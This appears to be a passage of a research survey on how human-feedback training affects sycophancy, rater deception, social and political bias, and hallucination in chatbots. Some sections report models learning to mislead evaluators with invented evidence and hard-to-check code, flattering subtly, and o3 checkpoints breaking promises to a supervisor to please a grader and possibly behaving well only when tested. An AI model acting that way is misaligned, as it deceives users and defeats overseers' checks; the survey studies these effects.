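Shapira and colleagues work out when the preference data will make a model more sycophantic. By the correlation rule, weak optimisation increases agreement with a false belief if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. To trace that gap back to people's choices, take every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, let P be the share of people who choose the agreeing answer, and compute

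B = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the average reward favours agreement exactly when B is positive.

B depends on how strongly people feel as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose the starting model gives one kind of correction and ten equally likely agreeing answers. People prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which they find absurd, only 1% of the time. B is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very gentle optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimisation nearly eliminates the absurd answer and makes the other nine more common. With β at 1, agreement is already more common than at the start.

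Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. They did not test this. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else's misconception. If the conjecture is right, ratings from users should push a model further towards agreement than ratings from hired labellers.

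The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the example from the start of this report, a reward gap of 0.5 with β at 0.5 raised a false answer's share from 30% to 54%. If that answer agrees with the user, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns the share to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces.

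The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the model starts with. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement even when the user only hints at an opinion. A model trained against the detector can learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, so whether it harms other abilities is unknown.

They did test the condition itself. A model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question in a set where the user had made a mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw different forms of sycophancy move in different directions.

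### When raters cannot spot the error

An answer can also win approval because its mistakes are hard to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 45 paid evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

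The table gives results before and after training with PPO. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
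| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the order of the table, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one case it backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's work, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

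Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the imperfect rewards and not in reinforcement learning itself.

A passage that long takes about fifteen minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes could only search for relevant lines, and they would probably have caught more errors with more time. Still, many production ratings come from people who spend less than three minutes on an answer. The programming reward only simulated human judgment, although its ratings matched those of real evaluators almost as well as the evaluators' ratings matched each other.

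The result also casts some doubt on hallucination rates measured by human raters. OpenAI's labellers counted fabrications in InstructGPT's responses based on supplied texts. If reinforcement learning made the remaining fabrications harder to notice, the true rate after training was higher than they reported. Nobody has measured that effect for InstructGPT.

### Training sycophancy down

Once developers measure sycophancy, they can train against it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the fast model that replaced it) scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning model) scored 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often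 with paying users.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, after the rollback and a change to its system prompt, so the improvement was over the repaired model. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI scored both models itself, probably with a measure close to the one it had used in training. Like the factual rewards, the new reward measured sycophancy directly, so its success is weak evidence that collecting more user ratings would help.

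OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 15 weeks after the faulty update began to reach users. The company does not say how long the training against sycophancy took, so this interval does not show how quickly the method works.

But users soon found GPT-5 too formal. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company said it was therefore making the model "warmer and friendlier". It promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted, though this figure covers much more than sycophancy.

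*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports comparable figures for Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April and identified 37,657 in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

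Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in that area half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in areas the new data had not targeted. The comparison used a stress test built from real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, so it doesn't measure how far the rate fell in ordinary conversations. Choosing those conversations may also have put Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage, much as TruthfulQA's choice of questions disadvantaged GPT-3.

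### Outside measurements by training stage

Open models let outsiders compare stages of training, whereas companies compare releases. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviours with different origins.

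Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Giving way to a user's objection was mostly limited to the released models. When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models usually kept the answer. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

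Preference training can evidently increase or reduce how often a model gives in. In Tülu-3, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. A developer therefore can't assume that a model was more honest before preference training. A language model supplied most of the preference judgments for both families, so these results are not direct evidence about human raters.

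Yao and colleagues also show why a common measure of sycophancy can mislead. They define a model's lead as the log-odds by which it favours its own answer over the suggested one, and the push as how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2 overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 6. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so released models changed their answers less often in a single exchange even though the push was at least as large as before. The larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

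Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests scored only the letter of an answer, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models. Other researchers doubt that sycophancy is a single quantity. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three suspected modes of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier given only the answers could barely tell the modes apart (57.8% accuracy), but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the 14th layer onwards. Reducing one mode might therefore not reduce the others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that the research does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

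### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training against a measured fault may also teach a model to hide it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this worry about GPT-5 in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025). He accepted that making obnoxious flattery subtler was a large short-term improvement, but argued that the model could learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. Claude's improvement spread to areas that were not targeted, which is some evidence against a purely superficial fix, but Anthropic's automatic scoring could miss subtle flattery.

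*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning more broadly, gives the worry some support. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models learn to pursue whatever they believe the grader rewards. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. If a model ignores the grader, its two copies should behave alike or follow the leaders' stated preferences.

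The test was a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Copies of an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when they had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, late checkpoints also chose the rewarded style more often than early ones did, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

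The grader in those documents is a program that scores code, not a person, and the released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RLHF makes chatbots seek approval. But a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could behave well on a sycophancy test because it recognises the test, and then flatter people when it predicts that its answers won't be checked.

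## Social and political bias before and after human feedback

RLHF has reduced social bias mainly where raters can see it. Chatbots trained on human feedback describe African Americans very positively when asked about them directly, but still judge people less favorably for writing in African American English. In politics, human feedback left OpenAI's early models closer to the opinions of liberals than of conservatives, possibly in part because of the views of the people who gave the feedback.

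### Bias by training step

OpenAI's null result on bias in 2022 came from comparing finished models. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, measured bias during training. They trained Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters to be helpful assistants, and tested each one after 50 and 100 steps of RLHF, then every 100 steps up to 1,000. They used the same feedback data for every model, and each model's checkpoints came from a single run, so any difference between a model's early and late checkpoints comes from more RLHF.

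The first of their three tests used BBQ questions whose text leaves out the answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ scores these questions as

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of stereotyped choices among the answers that name a person. A model that names someone 40% of the time, and picks the stereotype in three quarters of those answers, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The score can fall because the model says "can't be determined" more often or because its guesses become more balanced.

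In the second test, the model filled in the missing pronoun in Winogender sentences, such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending. Ganguli and colleagues correlated the probability of a female pronoun for each of 60 occupations with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A correlation of 1 means the model's pronouns mirror the job market, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The researchers take no position on which is better.

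The third test uses a prompt in which a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a popular class. The students' grades and test scores come from a real survey, and only the word "Black" or "white" changes between versions. The result is the difference in the probability of a "yes" between the two.

Each question came in three versions: alone, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a step in which the model wrote out how it could avoid bias before answering.

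Without the request, more RLHF lowered the largest model's BBQ score. It also reduced the gap against Black students from about 15 percentage points at step 50 to about 3 at step 800, but never closed it. More RLHF had no clear effect on the Winogender correlation, which stayed around 0.6, but late checkpoints tended to put almost all their probability on a single pronoun. Anthropic's earlier models had similarly become more definite about which jobs go with which gender.

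The request made a much larger difference. After 800 steps, it cut the largest model's BBQ score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also reasoned first. RLHF strengthened the effect. In the admissions test with the request, the model favoured white students by 15 points at step 50 and treated the groups equally at about step 600. By step 1,000 it favoured Black students by 10 points, so the last checkpoint did not give the most equal treatment. With reasoning, the model reached equality at about step 200.

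These are the best available results on how quickly RLHF changes bias, and they isolate its effect well. But they begin at step 50, so they don't show how biased the models were before RLHF or what the first 50 steps did. The request also lowered accuracy on BBQ questions whose text does contain the answer. Accuracy stayed high throughout, but it was highest with the question alone and lowest with the request and reasoning.

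Among BBQ's nine categories, bias was low for race, gender identity and sexual orientation even without the request, and higher for age, disability, physical appearance and social class. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the people collecting the training data had more often tried to provoke the model on race, gender and sexuality. If so, RLHF reduced the biases that these workers tested for.

### Dialect and covert prejudice

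A rater is much less likely to look for prejudice about how somebody writes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested for it with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. (Nature published the study later that year as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.) One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its pair begins "I am so happy". The prompt never mentions race. It asks what a person who says this tends to be like, and the association between a word x and the dialect is the average over all pairs of

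log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English)]

A positive score means the model links the word more strongly to African American English. Hofmann and colleagues got broadly the same results with unmatched tweets, which are more realistic because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. Its top five for writers of African American English were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant.

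The same method can also test decisions. Across 84 occupations, the models were on average less likely to link a job to a speaker of African American English than to a speaker of standard American English. The jobs they linked most strongly to African American English included cook, soldier and guard, and those they linked least included psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models preferred conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. These figures pool results from several models, including small, old ones, and are based on the probabilities of single words. They are evidence of an association but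 don't predict what a court would do.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to estimate the effect of human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in overt racism is large, but the change in covert racism is not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism but leaves it intact. The evidence that it stays intact is weaker than this suggests. OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a newer base model, so feedback was not the only difference, and the test used only about 18 measurements, so it could have missed a moderate improvement or worsening.

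In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran the cleaner experiment. They trained copies of the base model Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's published prompts and comparisons, using DPO and two other preference methods. Before this training, the model oddly linked both very unflattering and very flattering traits to African American English, and neutral ones to the standard dialect. None of the three methods changed that pattern much, while the model's associations with openly named racial groups changed more easily. Training for three passes instead of one, changing the preference data and switching to a Mistral base model also made little difference.

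DPO changed the associations even less when the model had first been fine-tuned on demonstrations, as production models nearly always are. On the matched tweets, trait scores changed by an average of 0.05 with that stage and 0.18 without it. But a company's preference training is far longer and more varied than the one to three passes over a public dataset used here, so RLHF could have a larger effect in production than it did in this 8-billion-parameter model.

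Full post-training can make a hidden association stronger. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and released versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether they agreed that black goes with guilt, weapons or other negative things, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the released model 8.1%. When asked to assign the words "black" and "white" to items such as a revolver and a wallet, the base model gave "black" the negative item 64.1% of the time and the released model 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

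To explain this, Sun and colleagues studied the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that, in ambiguous prompts, the released version internally represents "black" and "white" more as colours than as races. They argue that its safety training therefore never takes effect. But when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake as a control, the released 70B model chose the stereotype only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. This suggests that part of the 91.4% may reflect what English speakers associate with the colour black, which would make it a poor measure of how the model treats Black people. The comparison also covers all of Meta's post-training, so the difference can't be attributed to human feedback alone.

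Reward models are one possible source of dialect bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and frequently gave the African American version of a text a lower score. Training on such scores could make a policy less likely to use the dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested tended to continue African American English in the standard dialect. Reward model bias may help to explain this result, although pre-training text could also produce it.

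### Retests on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still show the prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts written in both dialects. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

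| Question | Change in percentage points | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first row may partly reflect that many readers equate a professional tone with standard English. The results in the hiring and intelligence rows are harder to excuse, because the paired texts have the same meaning.

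When Törnberg signalled race with a first name instead, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models favoured applicants with Black names over those with white names, by 3 points on average, and applicants with Arab names by 8. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained hard against name-based hiring bias, because any auditor can test for it by changing the name on an application from Emily to Lakisha, and have left less visible biases alone. He tested no base models, so this is a guess, but it fits the overshoot in Anthropic's admissions test and its low BBQ scores on race.

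In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the tweets from Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4o to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings on nearly every trait, with the largest gaps for how articulate they seemed. The bias grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, increased by about half. Many hiring tools rank candidates against each other, so tests that show one text at a time may understate the problem.

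Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias. This may be consistent with the finding that models show less bias when race is explicit, because their prompts labelled a tweet as African American English but never asked about African Americans. A model can learn to praise a group and still be biased against its dialect.

*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), a smaller test with 15 sentence pairs, similarly found that Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini rated the speaker trustworthy less often when the sentence was in African American English. None of the larger retests repeated the conviction and death-sentence tasks, so it is unknown whether the 2024 criminal justice results still hold.

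### Political opinions before and after feedback

Stereotypes have an agreed direction of improvement, but political opinions don't. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore asked which Americans a model's answers resemble. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared the probabilities of the answers with those of 60 social groups. For a question with N ordered options, the match is

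1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of places one would have to move the answers to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of a group picks the first of four options and half picks the second. A model that always picks the first scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, and one that always picks the last scores 0.17.

These are the average scores for OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and three later models trained on human feedback data.

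| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

In this study, the feedback-trained models matched every group in the table worse than davinci did, and the match with conservatives and poorer people fell most. People often cite the study more loosely, as showing that RLHF moved models to the left. The gap in match between liberals and the very conservative was 0.002 for davinci and 0.060 for text-davinci-003. It was already 0.033 for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI apparently trained on human feedback data without reinforcement learning, so the tilt did not begin at that stage. These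 models are successive releases and differ in more than feedback. AI21's feedback-trained model changed little and still matched moderates best.

The general loss of fit occurred because text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability on most questions, as in its 99% approval of Joe Biden, while real groups disagree among themselves. If 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no, a model that gives yes a 99% probability scores 0.61, while one that splits evenly between yes and no scores 0.90. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the minority views within each group.

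Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers slightly closer to that group's but left the gaps between groups in place. Political lean also varied by topic, and even the more liberal models answered more like conservatives on religion. These results come from forced multiple-choice answers, and a chatbot that normally declines to give its opinion may behave quite differently in conversation.

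Reward models also lean left, which links the bias more closely to preference training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was strong on climate change, but on taxes the models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

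Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using datasets such as TruthfulQA and a collection of science questions. They removed the little political content they found, about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the rest. The resulting models still favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases. A simple model of word patterns showed the same lean on only one of the four datasets, so differences in style don't explain most of it. The cause is unknown, but it can't be raters' political preferences, since the labels recorded only what was true. Rewarding accuracy therefore does not guarantee political balance. The researchers did not train a chatbot against these reward models, so we don't know how far the lean would carry over to one.

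### Two company evaluations

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in open-ended answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five phrasings per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it (a political form of sycophancy), stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

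Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so the improvement over o3 took about four months. It can't be attributed to human feedback because so much else changed between the models. A GPT-5 model also graded its own family. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

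OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, nearly a tenth of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) appeared a month later, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a party's health policy. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which graded the answers, gave these scores:

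| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The gaps among the top four are too small to matter. GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the setup, since Anthropic ran it without a system prompt but gave the Claude models one that asks for balanced political answers. The choice of grader mattered less than one might expect, since GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

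Since early 2024 Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. This training rewards answers for following a rule rather than for matching a rater's preference. Anthropic gives no scores for a model before and after this training, so the 94% and 95% don't show how much it helped.

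Ordinary users may perceive more bias than either automatic grader detects. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting a model to be more neutral made people trust it more.

### Whose judgments become the reward

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's models matched best resembled the labellers in the InstructGPT study, who were mostly young and well educated. Almost none of those labellers were 65 or older, one of the groups that every model matched poorly. They caution that different people may have labelled data for OpenAI's commercial models.

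The choice of raters affects the reward because a standard reward model gives each answer one score and cannot record disagreement between groups. Suppose raters compare an answer that makes fun of a dialect with a plain alternative, and the joke is chosen by 10% of raters who speak the dialect and 60% of those who don't. If speakers make up a tenth of the raters, raters choose the joke in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 55%, of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap in its favour is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

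Now suppose that the starting model gives the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the ideal policy tells the joke 55% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it tells the joke 88% of the time. A small minority's strong objection only slightly lowers the average, and optimisation with a low β then turns the narrow majority's preference into almost a rule.

Recruiting more varied raters partly works in this example. If half of the raters speak the dialect, the joke wins only 35% of comparisons, and at a β of 0.1 it almost disappears. But the new panel changes which side wins without producing a compromise. A developer may want exactly that for an insult. On a question that splits the public 55 to 45, however, a perfectly representative panel would still produce a model that takes the majority's side most of the time, the same collapse that Santurkar and colleagues found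 in text-davinci-003.

Recruiting more varied raters also can't correct biases that come from outside their ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different values even when they learned from the same preference data. Barnhart and colleagues trained a model on preference data translated into African American English, a rough substitute for collecting preferences from its speakers. The model became more inclined to link traits of all kinds to the dialect, but the overall pattern remained. However, GPT-3.5 produced the translations, and the preferences were still those of the original crowdworkers, so this didn't really test a broader panel.

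Explicit rules have worked better when the bias is easy to name. On BBQ, a single sentence asking for fairness reduced bias in Anthropic's largest model more than any amount of RLHF did alone, and it needed no new raters. But rules can overcorrect, as in the admissions test, and they work less well on dialect bias. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give both dialect versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap on about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but results were mixed when it saw both versions together. Asking the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning but was less reliable.

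A rule about race may fail on dialect because nothing in the prompt indicates that race is involved. Sun and colleagues tested a related idea in their word-association task by copying internal activity from a prompt plainly about race into Llama 3 8B. The share of biased answers fell from 97% to 71%, still well above the 50% that an unbiased model would give.

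## ChatGPT releases from o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI rarely shows how a single model changes during RLHF, but since 2025 it has reported some measure of hallucination with most of its releases. These figures cover models in public use, from the reasoning model o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Error rates mostly fell, often by half or more, but they rose three times.

| Newer model | Compared with | Measure | Change |
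|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | o1 | Wrong answers on PersonQA | 16% → 33% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | o3 | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | 65% lower |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 Thinking | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | 1.1% → 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Wrong claims on high-stakes prompts | 52.5% lower |
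| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Errors on three hard sets of prompts | About 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 92% → 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience v1.1 hallucination rate | 50% → 59% |

OpenAI measured the first six changes, and Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, measured the last two. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer, while "Instant" models reply quickly. In the newest families, Astra is the most capable model, Sol is for everyday work and Luna is smaller.

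### More answers and more errors from o3

OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA, the company's set of questions about public figures. If both figures are shares of all questions, the rest are questions the model did not really answer.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
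| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Right when it answers | 75% | 64% | 43% |

Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It answered many questions that o1 would have left unanswered, and got more than half of those extra answers wrong. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. o4-mini attempted more questions than o1 but got fewer right, because small models store fewer facts.

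Training with verifiable rewards could produce o3's pattern, since a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for abstaining. Such a reward eliminated abstentions in experiments by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI has not published a comparable test of o3 before and after its reasoning training, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Reasoning training doesn't have to have this effect, since the small GPT-5 reasoning model abstained on many SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer wrong claims than o3 in answers to ChatGPT-style prompts, according to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to browse the web effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge. Whatever raised o3's hallucination rate, OpenAI released a reasoning model without the problem less than four months after o3.

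### GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) accompanied GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It compares three reasoning models on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that can search the web. Aigazine reports these figures from it:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

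The second row is closer to what a user experiences. A response contains many claims, so a model that gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong can still make a major error in one of every 17 responses.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2's rate of responses with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because the rate had risen from 7.3% to 8.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That rise may be partly chance. With 2,000 independent prompts, the 95% interval for the 1.5-point increase would be about 1.7 points either way, which includes zero, though with 5,000 prompts it would exclude zero. The later fall of three points is larger than chance would explain at either sample size.

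After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had said that hallucination could stop a launch. An increase of the size measured in GPT-5.1 evidently did not.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update

Most people use ChatGPT's default model rather than its slower reasoning models. On 5 May 2026 OpenAI replaced that default with GPT-5.5 Instant, about two months after releasing the previous version. *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

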